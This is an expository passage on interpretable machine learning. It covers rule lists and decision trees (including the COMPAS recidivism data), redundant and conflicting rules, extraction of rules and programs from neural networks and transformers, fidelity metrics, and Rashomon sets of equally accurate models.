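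The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The CORELS lists had nearly the same imbalance, although they used only age, sex and previous offences. Black defendants in the data were younger and had more previous offences on average (4.4 compared with 2.6), so the conditions in the list applied to them more often. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this could also explain COMPAS's errors. The hypothesis is reasonable, but similar errors do not show that COMPAS works the same way, and a rule can be unfair even if it does not mention race.

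### What a rule states and what it leaves out

A rule can state the outcome directly, while a coefficient gives only one feature's contribution to a score. In the recidivism list, anyone with more than three previous offences gets a "yes", whatever their age or sex. A defendant can check this without arithmetic, and a critic can object to the threshold of three.

This rule is easy to interpret alone because the first three rules all have the same output, so their order makes no difference to the predictions. Other lists mix outputs. Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS to predict whether New York police officers who frisked or searched someone they suspected of carrying a weapon would find one:

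1. The reason for the stop was a suspicious object: yes.
2. Otherwise, the stop was on transit authority property: yes.
3. Otherwise, the stop was on housing authority property: no.
4. Otherwise, the stop was in Manhattan: yes.
5. Otherwise: no.

As in the lender's list, each rule applies only when none of the earlier rules does. The fourth rule therefore covers only stops in Manhattan that did not involve a suspicious object and were not on transit or housing authority property. If officers stop someone on housing authority property in Manhattan and have not seen a suspicious object, the third rule gives a "no", although the fourth rule read alone would give a "yes".

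The lists' predictions can also mislead. Officers found weapons in only 3.3 per cent of these stops, but the researchers trained the lists on data resampled to contain about equal numbers of stops with and without a weapon. A rule therefore predicts "yes" wherever weapons are more common than average, even if officers would find no weapon in the great majority of such stops.

A rule's output also doesn't show how close a case is to a threshold. Under the recidivism list, the prediction for a man with no previous offences changes from "yes" to "no" on his 21st birthday. A 30-year-old with three previous offences gets a "no", while one with four gets a "yes", the same output as one with forty. A developer can print each rule's accuracy beside it, but this figure covers all the cases the rule decides and doesn't show which are borderline.

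### Conditions that make no difference

A path in a tree can contain conditions that the decision does not need. Suppose a lender explains a decision to an applicant by giving the path "late payment, low debt, long employment: accept" from its tree. The late payment then looks like a reason for acceptance, although low debt and long employment are sufficient without it. Similarly, the path "late payment, low debt, short employment: refuse" makes low debt look like a reason for refusal.

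The tree has three questions, the fewest possible, because each of the three features can affect a decision. If the first question is about debt instead, the path for this applicant becomes "low debt, long employment: accept", which has no unnecessary conditions. But that tree needs four questions, and three of its five paths have unnecessary conditions, compared with two of four in the original. Every path in a tree has to begin with the same question, even when the answer doesn't affect a particular decision.

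In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) prove that a path through a decision tree can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. They consider a model that says "yes" if the first and second features are both present, or the third and fourth, or the fifth and sixth, and so on. A standard tree checks the pairs in order. Suppose a case has both features of the last pair but only the first feature of every other pair. Its path tests every feature, although the last pair alone guarantees a "yes". With 20 features, the path has 20 conditions where 2 would be enough. A rule set would need only ten rules of two conditions each and a default.

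Paths with unnecessary conditions also occur in trees that common tools have learned from public datasets. For some trees, 98 per cent of all possible cases followed a path with at least one unnecessary condition. In a small textbook example about whether to play tennis, one path predicts "play" when the day is overcast and humidity is high, but the humidity condition is unnecessary because the tree predicts "play" for every overcast day.

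*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), a longer study by the same three researchers, found the same problem in example trees from textbooks and research papers, and in trees from several learning tools. Optimal trees also had unnecessary conditions. In one tree from the GOSDT family of algorithms, three of the five conditions on a path were unnecessary. The study also proves that trees without unnecessary conditions can represent only a very restricted class of functions.

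Removing these conditions from an explanation is easy and takes a computer almost no time, even for a large tree. For the lender's applicant it works as follows:

1. Let the late payment be either yes or no, and keep the other two conditions. Every path that is still possible ends in acceptance, so drop the late payment.
2. Let debt vary as well. An applicant with a late payment and high debt would be refused, so keep low debt.
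3. Let employment vary instead. An applicant with a late payment and short employment would be refused, so keep long employment.

The remaining conditions are a sufficient reason. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the tree, whereas the number of possible cases can double with every feature. The result can depend on the order the algorithm tries the conditions in, because a path may contain more than one sufficient reason. The method keeps the tree's thresholds, so an explanation can use "income below $30,000" instead of the applicant's exact income.

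Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That conclusion depends on what the reader wants to know. The full path faithfully records the tests the tree applied, and someone checking the computation needs all of them. The path is misleading only when read as a list of the reasons for the decision, but people commonly read it that way, and the researchers warn that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

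Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, propose deliberately adding unnecessary conditions to explanations, so that companies can explain decisions without revealing enough for a competitor to copy the model. For example, a lender that refuses everyone with an income below $5,000 could tell a 19-year-old applicant that the reason was "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The researchers count this explanation as faithful because the lender could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for older people without changing any decision.

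The explanation is true in the sense that everyone it describes is guaranteed a refusal, but the applicant may conclude that being older would help. In the lending example, the same method could explain a refusal by "late payment, high debt and long employment", as if long employment had counted against the applicant. Zhong and colleagues would tell applicants that other reasons may exist, but applicants still would not know which of the stated conditions were unnecessary.

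### Rules that contradict each other

Rule sets have a different problem, because a case can satisfy two rules with different outputs. If a set contains "if no late payments, accept" and "if short employment, refuse", an applicant with no late payments and short employment satisfies both. One of the rules must then be wrong about the model's output for this applicant, and only the tie-breaking method determines which.

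Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, used a logic solver to check whether any possible case could satisfy two rules with different outputs. They checked every such pair in rule sets that two tools, Orange and Boomer, had learned from a wide range of datasets. Close to half of the pairs overlapped in Orange's rule sets, and 99 per cent did in Boomer's.

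Boomer builds weighted ensembles, which use overlapping rules by design to improve accuracy, so its result is less alarming than it looks. The study also counts possible cases instead of real ones. The solver excluded contradictions such as a length that is both 17 and more than 30, but it did not account for how different features are related, so some of the overlaps may involve people or objects that could not exist.

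Overlap still matters because it weakens what a reader can conclude from a single rule. Siala and colleagues prove that a rule's conditions guarantee its output if the rule overlaps with no rule that has a different output. If there are no such overlaps anywhere in the set and the rule has no unnecessary conditions, its conditions are a sufficient reason, so a person can copy the explanation straight from the rule. Otherwise, finding a sufficient reason may require a computer. Earlier work had shown that finding one is NP-hard for ordered lists, which makes long lists harder to explain in this sense than trees, though this is not a problem for a list of four rules.

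Many cases may not satisfy any rule. Antony and colleagues tested existing methods on twelve datasets and found that the rules from one method, IDS, applied to only 35 per cent of new cases on average, and those from another, RIPPER, to 31 per cent. The remaining cases received the default output. Low coverage is expected when the rules describe only the rarer class, as in the lender's two rules for refusal. But the explanation for a default decision is that the case satisfied none of the rules, which is more tedious to follow with fifty rules than with two.

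Antony and colleagues designed algorithms that select rules to cover as many cases as possible while limiting their number, length and overlap. The selected rules covered more than 2.5 times as many cases as those from IDS, an existing method. DefragTrees, another existing method, also had high coverage, but on seven of the twelve datasets it produced rules with eight or more conditions.

### Readable rules with an unreadable sum

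A weighted ensemble adds together the numbers attached to its rules, so it doesn't need a method for breaking ties between rules with opposite effects. The difficulty is that no single rule decides the output. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, examined three methods whose individual rules are easy to read. RuleFit takes rules from many trees and gives each a coefficient, FIGS adds up a small number of trees, and SIRUS combines short rules that recur in a large collection of trees.

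On a dataset about crabs, RuleFit produced two rules that used the same three features with slightly different thresholds. The first had a coefficient of −1.23 and the second +0.17. Each rule applied to 38 crabs in the training data, and 36 of them met both. For those 36, the two rules together lower the score by 1.06, but someone who read only the second rule would think that its conditions raised the score.

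A rule ensemble is a linear model whose features are rules, so two rules that apply to almost the same cases cause the same problem as any other pair of nearly identical features.

Some of RuleFit's rules were also nested, meaning that one rule applied to a subset of the cases covered by another. Seven of the crab rules used the same two features and formed ten such pairs. The average number of rules that applied to a new case ranged from 6.7 to 19.2 across five datasets, and one crab satisfied 35. In SIRUS, all ten rules contribute to every prediction, because each adds one value when its conditions hold and another when they do not. A boosted ensemble of 200 trees with four conditions per path uses up to 800 conditions for one prediction.

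Krishnamoorthy stresses that the problem is the work needed to trace a prediction, not a mathematical error. He counted rules and conditions but did not test how well people understood them. The most detailed examples come from a single training run on each dataset.

His own method allows each original feature to appear in only one tree, so different trees cannot set competing thresholds for it. Its model of heart disease data had about 75 conditions, compared with 1,247 for XGBoost, a popular boosted ensemble. Across twelve medical datasets, the method was slightly but significantly less accurate than XGBoost. It also relies on engineered features, which can make its conditions hard to interpret. One condition in the heart disease model subtracts an electrocardiogram reading from a code for the type of chest pain and checks whether the result exceeds −0.45.

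### Whether small optimal models avoid these problems

Supporters of rule-based models can reply that most of these problems come from models that are larger than necessary. The recidivism list has three rules and a default. Its rules never contradict each other, their order doesn't matter, and a reader can check every explanation by hand. Angelino and colleagues report that their lists were also as accurate as random forests, which combine many trees. Zhong and colleagues say that modern methods can find small rule-based models about as accurate as opaque ones.

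Siala and colleagues' results partly support this. They compared ordinary greedy trees with trees from a commercial tool for optimal trees, and looked for conditions that could be deleted because any extra cases the rule would then cover already got the same output from other rules. The late payment in the lender's path "late payment, low debt, long employment: accept" is such a condition. In the classification trees that had redundant conditions, they made up on average 33 per cent of all conditions in the greedy trees and 10 per cent in the optimal ones. The optimal trees were also about half the size, averaging 17 paths instead of 35, which may explain much of the difference.

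Optimising a tree does not remove unnecessary conditions, as the path with three out of five shows. The formula for the best tree includes the number of leaves, and deleting a condition from an explanation does not change that number. But this is the easiest of the problems to fix, since the algorithm for shortening explanations works on any tree.

The reply is less convincing when a problem needs a large model. Reducing λ allows longer lists, which Angelino and colleagues found varied more between splits of the data. The recidivism data may also be an easy case for the argument, because no method was much more than 66 per cent accurate, which left little room for a complex model to do better. All this evidence comes from tables of named features, not from raw data such as pixels.

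## Rules and programs extracted from neural networks

When a neural network predicts better than any small decision tree or rule list, people may still want rules that describe what it does. Researchers have extracted rules from trained networks since at least 1988. They either derive the rules from the network's units and weights, or run the network on many inputs and fit rules to its outputs.

### Rules derived from units

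The lender's scoring formula works like a single unit that turns on when the score reaches 2. Deriving rules from it means finding combinations of inputs that keep the unit on regardless of the other inputs. A late payment with high debt gives at least 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and a late payment with short employment gives at least 2 + 0 − 0 = 2. These are the lender's two sufficient reasons for refusal. In a network, an algorithm finds such combinations for each hidden unit and then combines the results.

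A unit with many inputs can need an enormous number of rules. For example, if a unit has 20 equally weighted inputs and turns on when at least 10 are present, each set of 10 inputs is a separate rule, which makes 184,756 rules of ten conditions each. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, report from their earlier work that algorithms of this type usually produce rule sets far too complex to understand. These algorithms also assume that every hidden unit is close to fully on or fully off, but training does not guarantee this.

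### Rules fitted to outputs

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, from the mid-1990s, extracts a decision tree from a network without examining the network's units. It grows the tree much as CART and C4.5 do, but the labels come from the network instead of the training data. Ordinary algorithms have fewer cases to learn from as they move down the tree, while TREPAN can generate more cases that satisfy the conditions so far and use the network to classify them. It considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

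Its questions can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", so a single question can cover the unit with 20 inputs. The rule for the lender's refusals becomes "late payment, and at least one of high debt and short employment".

TREPAN expands the most promising part of the tree first, which it finds by calculating

priority = (share of cases that reach this point) × (1 − fidelity at this point)

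Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four datasets, using networks with at most 40 hidden units and trees with at most 15 questions. They measured accuracy and fidelity (agreement with the network) on test cases.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
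| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees TREPAN extracted from neural networks were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They also contained fewer questions, averaging 10 for protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5, though TREPAN's questions were more complex.

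The promoter result shows why accuracy and fidelity should be measured separately. The tree agreed with the correct answers more often than with the network, so it described the task better than it described the network it was meant to explain.

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes many later variants, including one that removes unimportant inputs from the network before growing the tree. Any variant that uses only the network's classifications does not depend on how the network computes them. Craven and Shavlik present this as a strength, since TREPAN could equally describe a nearest-neighbour classifier. But it also means that two models with identical outputs would get the same tree, even if they worked in different ways.

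### What 95 per cent fidelity can hide

Fidelity is an average, so it can be high even if the rules disagree with the network about most members of a small group. Suppose that a network and a set of extracted rules both classify 1,000 loan applicants, 60 of whom are self-employed. If the rules disagree with the network about 40 of the self-employed applicants and agree about everyone else, their fidelity is 96%.

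| Applicants | Number | Rules and network disagree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 60 | 45 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 940 | 5 | 99.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

A self-employed applicant who relied on these rules would be misinformed three times out of four. TREPAN's priority formula can contribute to such a result. A branch that 40 per cent of cases reach, with a fidelity of 90 per cent, has a priority of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that 2 per cent of cases reach, with a fidelity of 20 per cent, has a priority of 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. TREPAN therefore improves the common branch first and may reach its size limit before improving the rare one.

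When one output is rare, the F1 score can reveal that the extracted rules miss it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses this score to measure fidelity on yes/no tasks. The score is twice the number of cases that both the rules and the network classify as "yes", divided by the sum of their separate "yes" counts. If a network flags 50 of 1,000 payments as fraud, a rule that never flags anything agrees with the network on 95 per cent of payments but has an F1 score of 0.

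A high F1 score can hide the rules' failure to reproduce the network's refusals of self-employed applicants. Suppose the network refuses 400 people, including 45 who are self-employed, and the rules refuse 360, none of them self-employed. They agree on 355 refusals, so the F1 score is 2 × 355 / (400 + 360) ≈ 0.93. The failure shows up only in a separate figure for self-employed applicants, and someone has to think of checking that group.

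*NN2Rules* (2022) checks whether the extracted rules agree with the network on the cases that the network gets wrong. Suppose a network is right 90 per cent of the time on a yes/no task and the rules are always right. The rules' fidelity, meaning how often they agree with the network, is 90 per cent, but they agree with it on none of its errors, so they don't help a developer understand those errors.

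A mathematical guarantee can have the same gap. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, which uses learning theory to estimate how many examples and questions a tree needs. With high probability, such a guarantee limits how often the tree and the model disagree on cases drawn from the same source as the examples. The loan rules above would still meet a limit of 5 per cent.

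### An attention head as interactions between features

Newer methods return to the weights, but start from learned features instead of single units. Friedman and colleagues' rules, such as the one about Montreal, come from rewriting the arithmetic of an attention head. Friedman and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder splits the vector at each position into input features, x ≈ Σ fₖ dₖ, with activations fₖ and directions dₖ.
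2. A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the head's output, provides the output features to be explained. Each has a direction u that measures how active it is.
3. The sum from step 1 replaces x in the formula for the attention score. The score from one position to an earlier one becomes a sum over pairs of features, a query feature q at the later position and a key feature k at the earlier one. Each pair contributes in proportion to

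   attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ

4. The same replacement in the head's output shows how much feature k promotes the output feature once the head attends to it:

   value score(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u

If both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule, written "k … q → u", which means that the output feature u becomes active when k appears anywhere before q. For example, one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small is active on "then" after "If", and this pair accounts for most of the feature's behaviour.

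An absence rule arises when a second key feature attracts more attention from q than the first but has a negative value score. For example, GPT-2 small has a feature that is active at the end of web addresses, with the rule ":// … com" unless "twitter" appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "com" gives an attention score of 2 to "://", which has a value score of 1, and an attention score of 0 to each of four other tokens, whose value scores are also 0. After softmax, "://" gets e² / (e² + 4) ≈ 65 per cent of the attention, so the output is 0.65. If "twitter" is added with an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.1, it takes 64 per cent of the attention and leaves "://" with 23 per cent, so the output falls to about 0.17. Most of the fall comes from the attention that "://" loses. The real feature seems to work similarly, since the value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared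 with 0.119 for "://".

Counting rules arise when several tokens compete. If one token has a value score of +1, another has −1, and both attract equal attention, the output is positive only when the first appears more often. Friedman and colleagues found a few counting rules, including one for a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

### Results on GPT-2 small

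The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible query-key pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 query features that attended most to each. They ranked these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by how much each pair affected the output feature on a small set of texts. The final description joins the best pairs with "or", so it predicts that the output feature is active if any of them is present.

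In tests of 100 output features from each attention head, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. The fit was worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. A hundred rules may still be easy to summarise. For a feature active on texts about cars, the rules include the word pairs "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat". Because the pairs do not interact, a person can read each one separately.

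Many output features already had such a suppressing feature, or distractor, in the first layer, and the proportion rose in later layers. Depending on the layer, 5 to 25 per cent of texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained a distractor, and the output feature was less active on these texts on average. To check that the distractor was the cause, the researchers added copies of a word that triggers it to the start of matching texts. The output feature became less active with each added copy.

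The rules come from the weights, which also determine how the network behaves on texts that nobody has collected, so the rules reveal exceptions that someone reading the activating texts would miss.

The test of the skip-gram rules was not strict, however. Half of the test texts were those that activated the feature most, and the rest were random texts on which it was inactive. A random text rarely contains both "://" and "com", so a rule that ignored the exception for Twitter would score almost as well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of texts makes it easier to show that rules cover the active cases than that they exclude the inactive ones. As with the self-employed applicants, the test contains few of the cases where the rules are likely to fail.

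The method also simplifies the head's computation. A rule treats a feature as present or absent, while the head adds up the strengths of many pairs, including pairs that depend on position. For example, "if" might attract attention from a "then" nearby but not from one much later. In later layers the rules describe combinations of features learned by the autoencoder, not words, so their meaning depends on how good those features are.

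### Translating a transformer into a program

Rules about one attention head do not add up to an algorithm for a whole task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate complete transformers into programs. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Their version, D-RASP, has four main operations:

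- **Select** calculates how strongly each position attends to each earlier one.
- **Aggregate** averages a variable over earlier positions, weighted by that attention.
- **Element-wise operations** transform the variables at one position, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do.
- **Project** turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

A program starts with only two variables, which token is at each position and which position it is.

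The translation can be exact because most of a transformer's operations are sums. In the first layer, the vector at each position is a token part plus a position part, so an attention score splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term is a table whose rows and columns are tokens or positions, so a person can look up how strongly "a" attends to "b" without knowing what the network's internal dimensions mean. The attention head's output splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, and the same procedure applies in later layers.

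Layer normalisation prevents an exact split because it divides each vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the parts together. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that dividing by a fixed constant instead would leave the network's outputs unchanged. They prove that if this is exactly true, some D-RASP program always gives the same outputs as the network. In practice, they train the constants and test whether the network still behaves almost as before.

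The resulting program is exact but usually unreadable. It has 56 lines for a one-layer network with four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network with four heads per layer. Each head creates a new version of every existing variable, and the feed-forward layer then doubles the total, so the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables it might compare, so the last layer alone adds about 16 million lines.

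### Pruning and simplifying the program

The second stage searches for a much shorter program that still behaves like the network. It attaches an adjustable gate to each connection, and a learned constant replaces whatever a closed gate blocks. Training penalises open gates and any change in the network's predictions. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method starts with connections between whole heads and layers, then splits only those that remain into finer parts.

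It then tries to replace the remaining tables and operations with known primitives from a small library, such as "attend to the same token", "attend to the previous position" and "keep only the largest entry". A replacement stays only if the program still matches the network closely enough. About a third of the select and project operations were replaced with primitives, but only 19 per cent of the feed-forward operations were. To understand the others, a person has to study the table or a sample of inputs and outputs.

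Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction for every tested token. If agreement were independent across tokens, a program that agreed with the network on 99.9 per cent of them would match on only about 90 per cent of inputs with 100 tested tokens.

For the task of naming the most frequent symbol in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs each shrank to three lines. The shortened programs average the tokens seen so far and output the one with the largest share.

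### A recovered program for nested brackets

One of the training tasks is a language of nested brackets that are never more than four deep. At each point in a string, the network must state which symbols could legally come next. Its recovered program works like this:

1. Average all the tokens so far, with equal attention to each. This gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string.
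2. Compare the shares. Allow another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of the start marker. Allow a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing ones. Allow the string to end if the two shares are equal.
3. Output the permitted symbols.

The start marker makes it possible to count with averages. After the marker and four opening brackets, the marker's share is 1/5 and the opening brackets' share is 4/5. With no closing brackets, the difference between the opening and closing shares is 4/5, which is not less than 4 × 1/5, so the program does not allow a fifth opening bracket. In a string twice as long with the same number of open brackets, the shares have a denominator of 10 instead of 5, and the comparison gives the same result. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit miscounted because it lacked this adjustment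 for length.

Step 2 is partly the researchers' interpretation, because no primitive matched the operation and they inferred the thresholds from how it responded to different shares. The rule in words slightly idealises the network's behaviour, since it is correct at every length, while the network got 98.3 per cent of strings right at lengths of 101 to 150.

### Which networks can be decompiled

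Huang and colleagues trained small networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks included sorting, copying, counting and recognising 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For each task they selected the network that did best on longer inputs.

| Tasks | Best network works on longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Decompiled successfully |
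|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The failures fit an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. A network without such a program may rely on shortcuts that work only at the lengths seen in training. One of the three unsuccessful algorithmic tasks was to determine whether a string contains an even number of ones. The network was right for 94 per cent of strings of the training length but only 63 per cent of the longest strings.

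Another possible explanation is that a failing network's errors on long inputs may be too erratic for any short program to reproduce. The researchers had tried to match each network at all lengths up to 150. To test this explanation, they took six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and required a match only up to 50 tokens. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation with constants still brought the match close to zero. The method could not find a simple program for these three, although they gave correct answers.

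Whether a network can be decompiled is also imperfectly linked to whether it generalises. Five networks recognised their formal languages at every length tested, but could not be decompiled because they depended on full layer normalisation. When the researchers retrained networks from ten random starting points, all ten generalised to longer inputs on one copying task, but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, two could be decompiled although none generalised well. Failure to decompile is therefore only weak evidence that a network has no short program, as Huang and colleagues partly acknowledge.

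### Following rules or being approximated by them

High fidelity alone cannot show that a network follows rules, as with the lender's rule list. Friedman and colleagues' rules are better evidence than a TREPAN tree because they come from the head's weights, and adding a distractor had the predicted effect. But the rule lists still approximate a weighted sum, and the approximation worsens in later layers.

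Every network that meets the layer-normalisation assumption has an equivalent D-RASP program, including networks with no simple method, so an exact translation does not show that a network uses a simple method. Better evidence is that some programs become very short and still match the network. The copying program is particularly convincing because it uses the method that other researchers had already proposed for this task. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that came next. On the most-frequent-symbol task, all ten networks trained from different starting points produced the same program.

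There are still reasons for caution. Pruning trains the gates and constants to reproduce the network's predictions, and the method sometimes fits new feed-forward layers to do the same, so part of the program is fitted to outputs, as a TREPAN tree is. Some of Drori's misleading circuits failed only on kinds of input that the search had not used. Huang and colleagues could have missed such failures, because they measured the match on random inputs of the same kinds and lengths as those used for pruning. A more demanding test would use a program to predict new errors, as Gao and colleagues did with their bracket circuit.

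The evidence suggests that some small transformers carry out short algorithms, at least approximately, and that current methods cannot find a short program in others that solve similar tasks. Bakalova (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, limits the claim that transformers carry out short algorithms to small models and simple tasks. The method also requires GPT-2's style of position encoding, which most current language models no longer use. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data are too varied. They think it might contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found attention heads in real language models that copy text the same way the recovered program does. They have not yet tested whether decompilation could extract such programs.

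## Different models with the same predictions

Even if a program matches a network on every input, other programs may match it too. The same is true of much simpler models. Suppose that a second lender computes

score = 4 × late payment + 1 × high debt − 1 × long employment

and refuses the loan when the score is 4 or more. All eight kinds of applicant get the same decision as from the first lender, whose coefficients were 2, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 2. But a late payment now seems to count for four times as much as high debt instead of twice as much. If the other two coefficients stay at 1 and −1, the late payment can have any coefficient above 1, as long as the threshold is the same number.

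Every such formula must give a late payment a larger coefficient than high debt, because a late payment alone leads to refusal and high debt alone does not. The late payment must also outweigh long employment, because an applicant with high debt is accepted if neither of the other two facts applies and refused if both do. Either debt or employment can have the larger coefficient in absolute value. Coefficients of 3, 2 and −1 for late payment, debt and employment, with a threshold of 3, give the same eight decisions, and so do 3, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 2.

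Models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same edit. Raising the debt coefficient from 1 to 2 makes the first lender refuse one more group of applicants but changes none of the second lender's decisions.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can also be equally accurate but disagree about individuals. If each misclassifies 10 of 100 loan applicants, they may make the same 10 mistakes, or they may disagree about as many as 20 people, whose loans then depend on which model the lender uses.

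Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all the models of a given kind that predict nearly as well as a reference model, which is usually the best one known. They call this the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = all models f in the class F with loss(f) ≤ loss(f_ref) + ε

Here F is the class, such as all linear models with certain features, f_ref is the reference model and ε is the permitted margin. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

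The statistician Leo Breiman applied the name "Rashomon effect" to prediction in 2001, arguing that many different models often explain the same data about equally well, so there is no single best explanation. If an analyst fits one model and reports which features it uses, those features may therefore only reflect the fitting method. Another analyst could get equally good predictions from the same data using other features.

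### Importance as a range

Fisher and colleagues respond by calculating a feature's importance for the whole set. For one model, they define its reliance on a feature as

MR = (loss after shuffling the feature's values among the cases) / (ordinary loss)

A model reliance (MR) of 1 means that shuffling the feature doesn't change the loss, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in the Rashomon set.

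Suppose that half of a lender's past borrowers defaulted. Of the defaulters, 90 per cent had made late payments, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and the same percentages had received calls from debt collectors. A model that uses only late payments is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Shuffling the late-payment values among borrowers raises its error rate to 50 per cent, so its reliance on late payments is 5 and its reliance on calls is 1. A model that uses only calls is equally accurate, but its reliance on calls is 5 and its reliance on late payments is 1. The range of reliance on each feature among equally accurate models therefore runs at least from 1 to 5.

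Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS risk scores. They did not have the proprietary formula, so they trained flexible models to predict the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County. They allowed a margin of about 10 per cent of the loss.

| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
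| Age, previous offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 | 3.61 |

The two ranges do not overlap, so every model in the set relies more on age, previous offences and the charge than on race and sex. However, the confidence intervals around the ranges overlap slightly. The reference model alone could not have supported this conclusion, because its value of 1.09 does not show how much other good models rely on race and sex.

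Applying the result to COMPAS itself also requires assuming that some model in the set relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Even if a model relies little on race, race may still affect its predictions indirectly. Fisher and colleagues note that previous convictions for minor offences may partly stand in for race, because arrest rates differ between groups.

When features overlap, as in the example of late payments and calls, the ranges are wide. Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among cases that match on all the other features. It measures what a model gets from that feature and could not get from the others. If two features were exact copies, both would have a conditional reliance of 1 in every model, even if every good model needed at least one of them.

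### Listing every good tree

For most kinds of model nobody can list the whole Rashomon set. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, managed it for small trees. With only ten yes/no features and at most four questions per path, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, so their method, TreeFARMS, has to exclude most of them without building them. It works as follows:

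1. Use GOSDT to find the tree with the lowest objective (error plus λ per leaf).
2. Set a limit slightly above that value. If the lowest objective is 0.33, a margin of 10 per cent puts the limit at 0.363.
3. Search again, and discard an unfinished tree only if its finished leaves already cost more than the limit. A search for the single best tree could discard a beginning that costs 0.34, but this search must keep it.
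4. Store the branches instead of the complete trees. If 1,000 versions of the left branch can each go with 1,000 versions of the right, 2,000 branches represent a million trees.

On the Monk 2 test dataset, TreeFARMS took about 46 seconds to find about 100 million trees within 10 per cent of the best objective. A Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 different trees in the same time. Other methods, which trained trees on many random parts of the data, found about 20,000. Most of the trees from the Bayesian method and these other methods fell outside the 10 per cent margin. On the COMPAS data, with a smaller λ and a margin of 15 per cent, about a trillion trees fell within the margin.

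These numbers overstate how much the trees disagree, because differently arranged trees can make the same predictions. For example, the lender's tree that begins with debt and the one that begins with the late payment would count as two different trees.

A complete list of the good trees also shows what they have in common. In a survey about whether people would accept a bar coupon, the most important features in every good tree were about how often the person went to bars.

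The list also helps to explain why retraining can produce a different tree. Xin and colleagues prove that if someone deletes a share k of the cases, the new best tree's objective on the full data was already within a fraction 2k / (old best objective) of the old best. For example, if the old best objective was 0.33 and someone deletes 1 per cent of the cases, the new best tree was already within about 6 per cent of the old best. With millions of trees that close together, a small change in the data can easily make a different one the best.

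### Whether a simple accurate model is likely to exist

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who co-wrote both studies, argues that if a dataset allows a large and varied set of accurate models, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. She thinks developers should then look for that model instead of explaining an opaque one. Xin and colleagues cite work by Semenova, Rudin and Parr showing that large Rashomon sets can contain models with useful properties such as interpretability and fairness.

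According to the argument, a simple model is likely but not guaranteed, and the class of models the set is drawn from matters. The 100 million trees for Monk 2 perform almost as well as the best small tree, but that tree may perform much worse than the best model of any kind. Suppose a machine fails when an odd number of its 20 switches are on, and each switch is independently on half the time. No tree with ten questions per path can do better than guessing, so all such trees are equally accurate. A huge Rashomon set of small trees would therefore not be evidence that a good one exists.

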